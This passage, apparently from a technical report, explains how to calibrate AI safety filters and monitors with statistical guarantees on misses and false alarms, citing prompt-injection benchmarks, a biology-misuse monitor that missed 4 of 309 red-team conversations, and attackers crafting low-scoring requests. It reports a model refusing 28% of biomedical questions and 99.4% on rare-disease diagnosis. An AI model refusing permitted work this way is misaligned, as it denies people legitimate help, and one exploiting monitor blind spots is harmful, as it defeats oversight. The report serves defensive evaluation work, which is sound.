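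On InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, a check had an overall failure rate of 2.9%, within its 10% limit, but allowed every attacked target field.

Role-stratified control instead gives each type of field its own limit and threshold. Across six models, it reduced successful attacks from 6.0% under a single overall limit to zero. But agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks when the check rejected every suspicious call, compared with 27.4% under the overall limit. When the check replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, they completed 25.2%, compared with 35.0%. Stricter limits presumably explain part of the difference, since the overall limit was 10% and the limits for the riskiest fields were 1% or 2%.

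Separate limits also need enough examples of each type. With *n*ᵣ calibration examples of a type, the lowest limit that the paper's basic method can certify is 1/(*n*ᵣ + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. The data contained at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords, for any one model. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee applies to the pool as a whole and not to credentials alone.

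An average can also hide where false alarms are concentrated. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks. It refused 28% of them overall, but none on two radiology benchmarks and 99.4% on a benchmark about diagnosing rare diseases. It refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which, from the paper's breakdown, works out to about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the rest.

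*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can use a finite calibration set to guarantee that a limit holds for every individual request. Someone therefore has to choose the groups of requests to which the limit applies, preferably before seeing the results.

### How much confidence

The calibration set is a random sample, and an unlucky one produces a threshold that is too lax. Let *R* be the true error rate of the finished check. An average guarantee states that

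E[*R*] ≤ *α*,

where the average is over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A high-probability guarantee states that

P(*R* ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *δ* is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that statisticians often call the second kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

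Average and high-probability guarantees can differ a lot when examples are scarce. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent cases with no tied scores, the true error rate of a standard conformal method follows a beta distribution. Suppose a developer has 99 unsafe examples and wants an average miss rate of at most 5%. The developer can then set the threshold so that the filter misses 4 of the 99. The true miss rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets, but it has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 9% chance of being above 8%. A high-probability guarantee with *δ* = 5% would allow only one miss among the 99, which would lower the average true miss rate to 2% but cause more false alarms.

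The stronger guarantee also requires more data. Keeping the error rate at or below 5% on average requires at least 19 examples of the relevant kind, while guaranteeing that limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59.

An average guarantee may be enough for a company that recalibrates many filters every week, because good and bad calibration samples tend to balance out. A regulator who approves one filter depends on a single sample and should ask for the high-probability version. Setting separate limits for several groups adds more chances for a limit to fail, so Rahman and colleagues divide *δ* equally among the groups. With this method, a developer who wants 95% confidence that four limits all hold needs 98.75% confidence in each.

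### Who decides that a case is unsafe

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove properties of filters mathematically but found that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification to prove them against. They instead defined a harmful region around a classifier's internal representations of prompts already known to be harmful, so their results depend on which prompts they used.

A written definition helps, but it can leave common cases undecided. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a model that labels whether conversations involve biological harm. The model should answer yes if a conversation links biological agents to deliberate harm, and no if the conversation has a clearly permitted purpose, such as education or history, and gives no guidance for an attack. A school essay on the 2001 anthrax letters fits both rules, so two careful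 labellers could disagree about it.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* traces misses and false alarms to material with both peaceful and harmful uses. Specialist knowledge does not remove this ambiguity. One of the three false alarms the paper describes was a protein from tick saliva that researchers use to study blood thinners.

The meaning of a 5% false-alarm limit can also depend on where the labels come from. In Schirmer and colleagues' red-teaming data, a conversation's label comes from a rating of how well the attack succeeded. In their mathematics data, "unsafe" means that another model judged the final answer wrong.

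### A guarantee rewritten so that it can be tested

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a filter for biological misuse:

> Our filter is at least 95% effective at stopping dangerous biology requests, with 95% confidence.

Nobody could disprove this, because the developer could choose the rate, unit and test cases afterwards. A testable version might read as follows.

| | Specification |
|---|---|
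| Rate | The miss rate is the share of unsafe conversations in which the filter raises no flag before the first harmful reply would reach the user. |
| Unit | One case is a whole conversation. No two test conversations use the same attack template. |
| Population | Outside red-teamers hold the conversations in English with the model that the developer will release. The limit applies separately to acquiring, producing, enhancing and delivering a biological agent. |
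| Confidence | The miss rate is at most 5% in each of the four classes, with at least 95% confidence that all four limits hold. |
| Labels | A conversation is unsafe if at least two of three biosecurity specialists, who cannot see the filter's verdicts, find that a reply gave practical help toward causing harm, under a written definition with worked examples. |

The rate includes a deadline because a flag raised after the harmful reply is too late. Gao lists timing among eight items that any claim about a monitor should specify. During the test, the filter records its verdicts without blocking anything, so the specialists can see what the model would have answered. The guarantee therefore does not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and covering them would require a separate test.

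The developer also has to fix the number of conversations and the pass mark in advance. With 300 unsafe conversations in each class, the filter could pass if it missed no more than six in any class. A filter with a true miss rate above 5% in some class would have less than a 1.25% chance of passing that class. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% in every class would pass all four about 88% of the time. The smallest possible test would use 86 conversations per class and allow no misses, but the filter with a 1% miss rate would pass it only about 3% of the time.

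Published results can be much clearer than the invented claim and still not meet this specification. OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that a biology monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe. If those conversations were independent, the result supports a miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But the card doesn't include a breakdown by type of misuse. If the 309 conversations were split evenly among four classes, each class would have about 77, too few to certify the 5% limits even with no misses.

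## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Suppose a developer has a finished classifier that scores requests by danger, a 5% cap on misses, and 99 requests that experts have labelled unsafe. A threshold at which the classifier misses about 5% of the 99 is often too lax. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and each time chose the most permissive threshold that kept the observed error within 5%. The true error rate was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

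Four methods correct for this using a calibration set, made up of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. The conformal p-value and conformal risk control limit the average error rate over possible calibration sets. The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm and calibration with an upper confidence bound limit the error rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The developer has to finish the classifier before scoring the calibration examples and calibrate again after any retraining.

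### The conformal p-value

Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. With 99 calibration examples, the score of a new unsafe request is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. A filter that clears a request only when its score is among the five lowest therefore clears 5% of unsafe requests on average. This argument uses only ranks, so the scores do not have to be accurate probabilities or follow any particular distribution.

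The conformal p-value turns the rank into a fraction. For a new request *x* and *n* unsafe calibration examples,

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of unsafe examples that score no higher than *x*) / (*n* + 1).

The filter clears the request if *p*(*x*) is at most *α*, the cap on misses. If 3 of the 99 unsafe examples score no higher than the new request, the p-value is 4% and the filter clears the request. If 10 of them do, the p-value is 11% and the filter flags it. The p-value measures how unusual such a low score would be for an unsafe request, not the probability that the request is unsafe.

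Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built an alarm of this kind that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration is likely to exceed a limit. They calibrated it on 50 simulated flights that had become unsafe. The pilot can watch the p-value during a maneuver, and the alarm sounds when the p-value reaches the chosen miss rate. They repeated the calibration with 10 different sets of unsafe flights and tested the results on 500 simulated flights. The observed miss rate stayed below the target.

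### Switching the direction

To bound false alarms instead of misses, the developer calibrates on safe examples and reverses the comparison. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

| | Certify safety | Flag risk |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The case is unsafe | The case is safe |
| Calibration set | Unsafe examples only | Safe examples only |
| The p-value counts | Unsafe examples that score as low as the new case, or lower | Safe examples that score as high as the new case, or higher |
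| If the p-value is at most *α* | Clear the case | Flag the case |
| Error with a guarantee | Misses | False alarms |
| Error without one | False alarms | Misses |

The other three methods can also cap either type of error. Tong and colleagues describe their algorithm for a generic "class 0" and note that the user can swap the labels. With 99 labelled examples and a 5% cap, a conformal method allows 4 errors on those examples, whether they are false alarms on safe examples or misses on unsafe ones.

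The error without a guarantee depends on how well the classifier's scores separate the two classes, so the developer has to measure it separately.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to errors that come in degrees. Each calibration example has a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the developer chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

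(total loss on the calibration set + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct flag, *B* is 1 and the numerator is the number of misses plus one. With 99 unsafe examples and a 5% cap, the filter can miss 4 of them, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. A fifth miss would raise the figure to 6%. The p-value method gives the same threshold whenever every loss is 0 or 1.

The extra *B* stands for the loss on the next case. That loss is still unknown, so the method assumes the worst, which is that the filter will miss the case. If the average loss over all 100 cases is at most 5% under that assumption, it is also at most 5% with the real loss. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss is at most 5% too.

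In one of the paper's examples, a model marks the pixels in a medical image that show a polyp, and the loss is the fraction of the polyp the model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% cap, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. A developer of an agent monitor could define the loss as the share of a session's harmful steps that the monitor clears, or give severe misses a higher loss than mild ones.

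Making the check stricter must never increase the loss on any example. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever cap the developer chose. Misses satisfy the condition because lowering the threshold can only turn misses into flags.

The choice of calibration examples also determines which rate the cap applies to. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for an agent that operates a phone. It counts a loss when the agent carries out a harmful action, but it calibrates on safe and harmful actions together, so it caps the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. Like Rahman and colleagues' *V*, this share is easy to keep low when harmful cases are rare. Calibrating on harmful actions alone would cap the miss rate instead.

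### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

With 4 misses allowed among 99 examples, the threshold has a 44% chance of being too lax. Tong, Feng and Li's umbrella algorithm reduces that chance to a chosen level *δ*, such as 5%. They call it that because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

Let *q* be the score below which exactly 5% of all unsafe requests fall. Nobody knows *q*, but any threshold above it misses more than 5%. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 99 calibration scores, so that the filter misses one example. That threshold is above *q* only if at most one of the 99 examples scored below *q*. Each example has a 5% chance of doing so, which makes the number that do a binomial variable, Bin(99, 0.05), and

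P(Bin(99, 0.05) ≤ 1) = 0.95⁹⁹ + 99 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 3.9%.

This is within the allowed 5%. With two misses the probability would be 12.2%, so the developer can allow only one.

| Misses allowed among 99 unsafe examples | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 44.5% |

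A developer who wants 95% confidence must therefore move the threshold from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest. The filter will then also flag every safe request that scores between the two. The number of such requests depends on the classifier, but the two thresholds get closer together as the calibration set grows. With 999 unsafe examples, the average guarantee allows 49 misses and the 95% guarantee allows 38.

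### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest threshold that calibration can justify is the lowest unsafe score, at which the filter misses none of the examples. Even this threshold is too lax if all *n* examples happened to score above *q*, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

This is why the minimum given earlier is 59 examples. With 58, the algorithm cannot certify any finite threshold, so only a filter that flags everything meets the guarantee. For the average guarantee, the minimum is the smallest *n* for which 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

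| Cap on the error rate | Minimum for an average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums are only for setting the threshold. A developer who also needs unsafe examples to train the classifier has to split them between the two tasks. Tong, Feng and Li's algorithm by default uses half of the protected class for training and half for the threshold. They applied it to forecasting state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a killing. That left about 30 for the threshold, too few for a 5% cap with 95% confidence. They suggest that a 20% cap on missed killings, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if analysts could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

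A developer with too few examples can also add an assumption about the data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) discusses a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, about half of the 59 that the umbrella algorithm would need to set its threshold. The paper's alternative assumes that the measurements in each class follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and calculates the threshold from the fitted curve. This method has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on the lowest-scoring unsafe cases following the curve. That would be a risky assumption for a misuse filter, because attackers try to write unsafe requests that score unusually low.

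### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test results. The developer calculates it for each candidate threshold and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the cap. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard choice for counting misses, is the value of *r* that satisfies

P(Bin(*n*, *r*) ≤ observed misses) = *δ*.

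At 95% confidence, the bound is 4.7% for one miss in 99 and 6.2% for two, so a 5% cap again allows only one miss. The umbrella algorithm gives the same limit because both methods use the same binomial calculation.

For losses that come in degrees, a developer can use a more general formula such as Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)) to the observed average. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses it to limit the share of false claims in a model's answers about images. For simple misses, the formula requires more examples than necessary. With 99 examples its margin is about 12 percentage points, and even a filter with no observed misses would need 600 examples to meet a 5% cap.

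Upper confidence bounds are also useful when there is no score to put a threshold on. Many filters are general-purpose language models that receive written instructions and answer only "block" or "allow". *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the instructions instead. In the simpler of its methods, a model writes 20 versions of the instructions, and the researchers test each one on held-out unsafe examples. They keep the versions whose upper bound on the miss rate is within the cap and choose the one that lets through the most harmless text.

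Because any of the versions could pass by luck, Jawad and colleagues divide the allowed 10% chance of failure equally among the 20, which makes the test much harder. One of their datasets, Deepset, had 149 unsafe examples for calibration. Under a 10% cap on misses, a single version could miss 9 of them and pass, but each of 20 versions could miss only 5. None of the 20 passed, with either of the two models they used as the filter. (A score avoids this problem because its thresholds are nested, meaning that a stricter one catches everything a laxer one does.)

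Their other method repeatedly rewrites the instructions based on earlier results. The model doing the rewriting receives only limited information about the calibration examples, which preserves the guarantee. The researchers tested the method on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents and other outside text, using 903 unsafe calibration examples. With GPT-4o mini as the filter, the results on separate test data were as follows.

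| Cap on misses | Observed misses | False alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% |

Meeting the 10% cap on misses doesn't require a 42% false alarm rate. The simpler method found instructions that met the cap with 6% misses and only 16% false alarms. Both methods used the same filter model and examples, so the difference came from how well each one searched. To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated the rewriting method on 50 random splits of the data. Under a 20% cap, it found an acceptable version in 49 of them, and all 49 versions stayed within the cap on test data. Their miss rate averaged 9%, so the method was much stricter than it needed to be.

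### How false alarms rise as the cap on misses tightens

The trade-off is easier to see in fire detection because the classifier stays fixed and only the threshold changes. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two small, publicly available image detectors on 4,306 photographs. At the same conventional threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

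Sandireddy then calibrated each threshold on the fire and smoke images in half of the data and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. Two detectors and three ways of turning a detector's output into one score per image gave six combinations, all of which met every target on average.

| Cap on misses | False alarms across the six combinations |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
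| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

Tightening the cap from 10% to 5% raised the false alarm rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, while tightening it from 5% to 1% raised it by 5 to 20 points. Some of the hardest images contained a tiny distant fire or a faint plume, and a detector could give them a score of zero, in which case no threshold can separate them from empty scenes that also score zero. The worst results at the 1% cap came from a scoring rule that ignored very small detections. Sandireddy had added the rule on the assumption that such detections are often noise, but in the hardest images they were the only evidence of a fire.

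A developer of a misuse filter should expect the same pattern if the classifier scores a few attacks as completely harmless. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would block much of the ordinary traffic, so a strict cap on missed attacks is practical only with a classifier that gives those attacks a higher score. Sandireddy's result also shows that calibrating on one mixed class doesn't cap the miss rate for each kind of example in it. Under the 5% cap, the detectors missed more than 8% of images that showed only smoke, offset by a lower miss rate on images with both smoke and fire.

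### ConformalGuard and the problem of coarse scores

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits the other type of error. It uses the conformal p-value, calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, to cap an email filter's false alarms at 1%. The filter may flag up to 19 of those emails, since (19 + 1)/2,001 is just under 1%.

They compared BERT, which they had trained for the task, with two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), which they asked for the probability that an email was phishing. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious or unwanted ones. The baseline was ordinary tuning, which picks the threshold that appears to meet the 1% target on a separate validation set. Recall is the share of bad emails that the filter catches, or one minus the miss rate.

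| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Recall, tuned | Recall, conformal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.887 | 0.564 |

The conformal threshold kept all three classifiers within the target. BERT's misses barely increased, but GPT-4o's rose from about 11% to 44%, which Bista and colleagues consider too many for GPT-4o to be usable at this target.

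GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so large groups of emails shared a score and a threshold had to flag or clear each group as a whole. At one threshold GPT-4o had 1.5% false alarms, which was above the target. At the next it had 0.1%, far below the target, but the filter missed every bad email in the group between the two. GPT-4o's results were identical for every target tested from 0.1% to 1%, and Claude's were identical at 1% and 5%. A developer who gradually relaxes the target may therefore see no benefit at first, then a sudden jump in detections.

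Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of recalibrating scores, did not help. Both replace each score with a more accurate probability while keeping the scores in the same order, so emails that had the same score before still have the same score afterwards.

More finely graded scores helped. Averaging three GPT-4o runs, with some randomness in the answers, produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732, compared with 0.285 for a single such run. False alarms stayed at about 0.5%, but this method needs three times as many model calls. Another option is to break ties at random, so that the filter flags just enough emails in the borderline group to reach its false-alarm limit. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 0.800 with 1.1% false alarms on the test set, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number. That may be acceptable for choosing which emails to sample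 for review, but it is harder to defend when the filter refuses one user and answers another who sent the same request.

The comparison with ordinary tuning probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. If Claude's tuned threshold really flags 4% of legitimate emails, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, and the chance of seeing only 17 (the 1% target) would be negligible. The tuning rule likely chose a score shared by many emails and then flagged the whole group. A more careful rule might have found the same threshold as the conformal method. Bista and colleagues point out that the conformal method does not improve a classifier's ability to tell emails apart, and that its benefit is that it sets a valid threshold before anyone has labels from actual use.

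The recall figures may also be too high. A simple text classifier identified an email's source collection with 97.7% accuracy, so the filters may have partly learned to recognize the collections instead of the threat.

The size of the calibration set affected the spread of BERT's false alarm rate more than its average. With 100 legitimate emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so an individual calibration could easily exceed 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points. The researchers recommend using at least 1,000, roughly ten times the minimum needed to guarantee an average false alarm rate of at most 1%.

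They also tested calibration on emails from a different source. BERT, calibrated on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, had 2.1% false alarms on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection, compared with 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, had 1.7%, compared with 0.1% when both sets came from Enron. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. An ordinary change in where messages come from, with no attacker involved, was therefore enough to push false alarms over the limit.

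### What wrong labels do

All four methods assume that every calibration example is labelled correctly. Suppose 5 of the 99 "unsafe" requests are really harmless and have the five lowest scores. The conformal threshold is then the fifth-lowest score, and the four examples the filter misses are all harmless. The filter catches every truly unsafe example in the set, but its threshold is lower than the cap requires, so it raises more false alarms than necessary.

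*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that wrong labels can make a threshold much stricter than intended. If the protected class is taken to be unsafe requests, 15% of the requests labelled unsafe in one of its simulated examples are really safe. With correct labels and plenty of data, capping misses at 5% would result in a false alarm rate of about 36%. With the wrong labels, a threshold that appears to miss 5% of unsafe requests really misses about 0.6%, and the false alarm rate rises to about 70%. The guarantee still holds, but the filter is much less useful.

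The opposite mistake, marking unsafe requests as harmless, is more dangerous. It keeps those requests out of the calibration set. This does little damage if the mistakes are random, because it only makes the set smaller. But labellers are most likely to overlook well-disguised requests, which may also get low scores from the classifier. Suppose they overlook 5% of unsafe requests and the filter clears all of those. A filter calibrated to miss 5% of the rest would then miss nearly 10% of all unsafe requests, and no test using the same labels would reveal it.

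Experiments on image classification show both effects. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used a conformal method that gives each image a set of possible labels, aiming to include the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated it on one annotator's labels, about 5% of which were wrong, it included the right label about 93% of the time, so it was more cautious than necessary. When they simulated a different kind of error, by giving examples of the rarest class the label of the most common one, the success rate fell below 90%. They note that this kind of error is not unusual in medical data, where annotators are likely to mark rare abnormal cases as normal. Harmful requests are also rare and easy to overlook, so safety data may well have the same problem. More generally, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023)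 shows that wrong labels can push the error rate in either direction, depending on how the scores are distributed.

For a check that flags risk, contamination usually means that some of the "safe" calibration examples are actually unsafe. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this typically keeps false alarms below their cap but makes the check worse at detecting real outliers. The loss can be severe when the cap is strict. Suppose a developer caps false alarms at 0.1% and calibrates on a sample of ordinary traffic, treating it all as safe although 1% is harmful. The threshold can flag at most 0.1% of the sample, so even a perfect classifier would catch at most a tenth of the harmful requests in it.

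In the 2025 paper, people check a limited number of the most suspicious examples in the "safe" set, for instance 50, and remove only those they confirm as outliers. Removing every high-scoring example would also discard some that really are safe. The threshold would then be too low, and false alarms could exceed the cap.

Yao and colleagues correct the threshold using an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Their correction makes the threshold less cautious, so an estimate that is too high can break the guarantee. An estimate that is right on average will still sometimes be too high, so it doesn't give the promised confidence. The developer has to use a deliberately low estimate, which leaves the filter somewhat stricter than it needs to be.

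## Abstaining when neither verdict is supported

A check with one threshold labels every case safe or unsafe, so a developer who caps one error rate has to accept whatever the other turns out to be. A check can meet caps on both if it can also abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to another check, a person or a fallback. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the check gives a verdict.

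### Two thresholds

The developer sets a lower threshold using unsafe examples, so that few of them score below it, and an upper threshold using safe examples, so that few of them score above it. Any of the calibration methods described earlier can set these thresholds. The check clears cases below the lower threshold, flags cases above the upper one and abstains in between. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, contrast this approach, in which the designer caps both errors and minimizes abstention, with the Neyman–Pearson approach.

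Suppose the scores of safe cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of unsafe cases follow the same curve centered on 2. With a single threshold and a 5% cap on misses, the classifier flags 36% of safe cases. Adding a second threshold reduces false alarms to 5%, but the classifier then abstains on the 31% of cases that score between the two thresholds. The last column of the table shows a better classifier, whose unsafe scores center on 4.

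| Cap on each error | Clear below | Flag above | Abstains | Abstains, better classifier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.28 | 14% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 1.64 | 31% | 0% |
| 1% | −0.33 | 2.33 | 62% | 4% |
| 0.1% | −1.09 | 3.09 | 86% | 18% |

Tightening both caps from 5% to 1% doubles the share of cases without a verdict, to well over half. The better classifier can meet the 5% caps with a single threshold, so it never has to abstain.

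Real classifiers vary just as widely in how often they abstain. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that gave a verdict on about 97% to 99% of legal clauses and left the rest for review. It was wrong on roughly 1% to 3% of the clauses it decided, but a plain classifier that decided every clause had a similar error rate, so abstaining improved accuracy little. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible outcomes, which should include the true one 90% of the time. It came close to that target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes and so gave a doctor no useful information.

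The caps in the table limit errors as a share of all unsafe or all safe cases, including those on which the check abstains. Under the 5% cap, the check clears about 7% of the unsafe cases on which it gives a verdict. A developer who reports a miss rate for a check that can abstain should therefore say which cases the rate covers.

### Chow's rule

If the designer knows what a review costs, the cost rule extends to abstention. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in 1970. Let an error cost 1, a review cost *c*, and *p* be the probability that the case is unsafe. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, Chow's rule is to

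- clear the case if *p* < *c*
- flag it if *p* > 1 − *c*
- abstain otherwise.

If a review is a fifth as bad as an error (*c* = 0.2), the check abstains when the chance of harm is between 20% and 80%. If a review is more than half as bad as an error, the check should never abstain, because the likelier verdict has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

The same reasoning works when the two errors have different losses, *c*_miss and *c*_FA. If a review has loss *c*_rev, clearing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when *p* < *c*_rev/*c*_miss, and flagging does when *p* > 1 − *c*_rev/*c*_FA. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a review. Without review, the check should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. With review, it should clear requests below 0.01%, flag those above 90% and send the rest to a reviewer. Both forms of the rule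 assume that the reviewer is always right.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes two alternatives for designers who cannot assign a numerical penalty to sending a case to review. They can cap the error rate among decided cases and maximize coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides, or set a minimum coverage and minimize that error rate. Setting a minimum coverage suits an operator whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases a day.

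### Selective risk and the risk–coverage curve

The error rate among decided cases is called the selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

selective risk = P(the check gives a wrong verdict) / P(the check gives a verdict),

where the denominator is the coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows how many verdicts a user must give up to reach a particular error rate.

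Selection with guaranteed risk takes a finished classifier and finds a confidence level below which it should abstain. The developer ranks the labelled examples by the classifier's confidence and tries a cutoff in the middle. If the upper confidence bound on the error rate above that cutoff is within the target, the developer tries a lower cutoff next, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples take 13 steps. The method divides the allowed chance that the guarantee fails equally among the steps.

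Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 99.9% confidence. A prediction counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses. One of their classifiers, ResNet-50, gave these results on separate test images:

| Limit on selective risk | Observed selective risk | Coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7% | 6.3% | 95% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 88% |
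| 3% | 2.7% | 71% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 38% |

Selective risk is a poor target for a safety check because, like overall error, it combines misses and false alarms. When harm is rare, a filter that clears everything has a low selective risk and full coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave controlling the two errors separately to future work.

A combined limit can also allow many misses when harm is fairly common. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that releases lung cancer patients without review, flags them as urgent or defers them to a doctor. About 23% of the patients had the outcome the system was meant to predict, so a 10% limit on overall error would still allow it to release up to 44% of the patients with that outcome.

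### Conformal selection

Someone who relies on a check's clearances may care most about what share of the cleared cases are bad. Conformal selection limits that share directly. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) developed it for tasks such as shortlisting job applicants and possible drugs. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied it to the outputs of AI models. The method either certifies that an output meets a chosen standard or abstains and leaves the output to a human expert.

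The developer first uses labelled outputs to train a model that predicts quality, then sets aside *n* others for calibration. Each new output gets the p-value

*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with at least as high a predicted quality) / (*n* + 1).

The earlier conformal p-value used only unsafe examples. This one includes both good and bad examples in *n*, so it depends on how common bad outputs are.

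The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once, then chooses which of the *m* new outputs to certify. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *αk*/*m*, and certifies the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values. This amounts to choosing the most permissive quality threshold for which

[*m* / (*n* + 1)] × (1 + bad calibration outputs above the threshold) / (new outputs above the threshold) ≤ *α*.

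With 999 calibration outputs and 1,000 new ones, the first factor is 1. If 19 bad calibration outputs and 400 new outputs are above a threshold, the estimated bad share is (19 + 1)/400, or 5%, so the method can certify all 400 under a 5% limit.

Conformal selection limits the share of certified outputs that are bad, which is very different from limiting the miss rate. If 200 of the 1,000 new outputs are bad and about 20 of them are among the 400 certified, the miss rate is about 10%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are bad, the method can certify everything, because the bad share is just 2%, and the miss rate is then 100%. Conformal selection is therefore better suited to outputs that are often bad, such as draft medical reports from a weak model, than to a search for rare attacks. Its guarantee is also an average over batches, and a batch in which it certifies nothing counts as having no errors.

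Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models and a 5% limit. It certified about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B, which was wrong less than a quarter of the time, but almost none from OPT-13B, which was wrong about half the time. Accepting answers that a model rated at least 95% likely to be right exceeded the limit. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for the method to work well.

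A certified output can still contain errors if the standard for acceptability allows them. In a second experiment, on chest X-ray reports, a report counted as acceptable if it matched a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a certified report could be wrong about two.

### Systems that hand on doubtful cases

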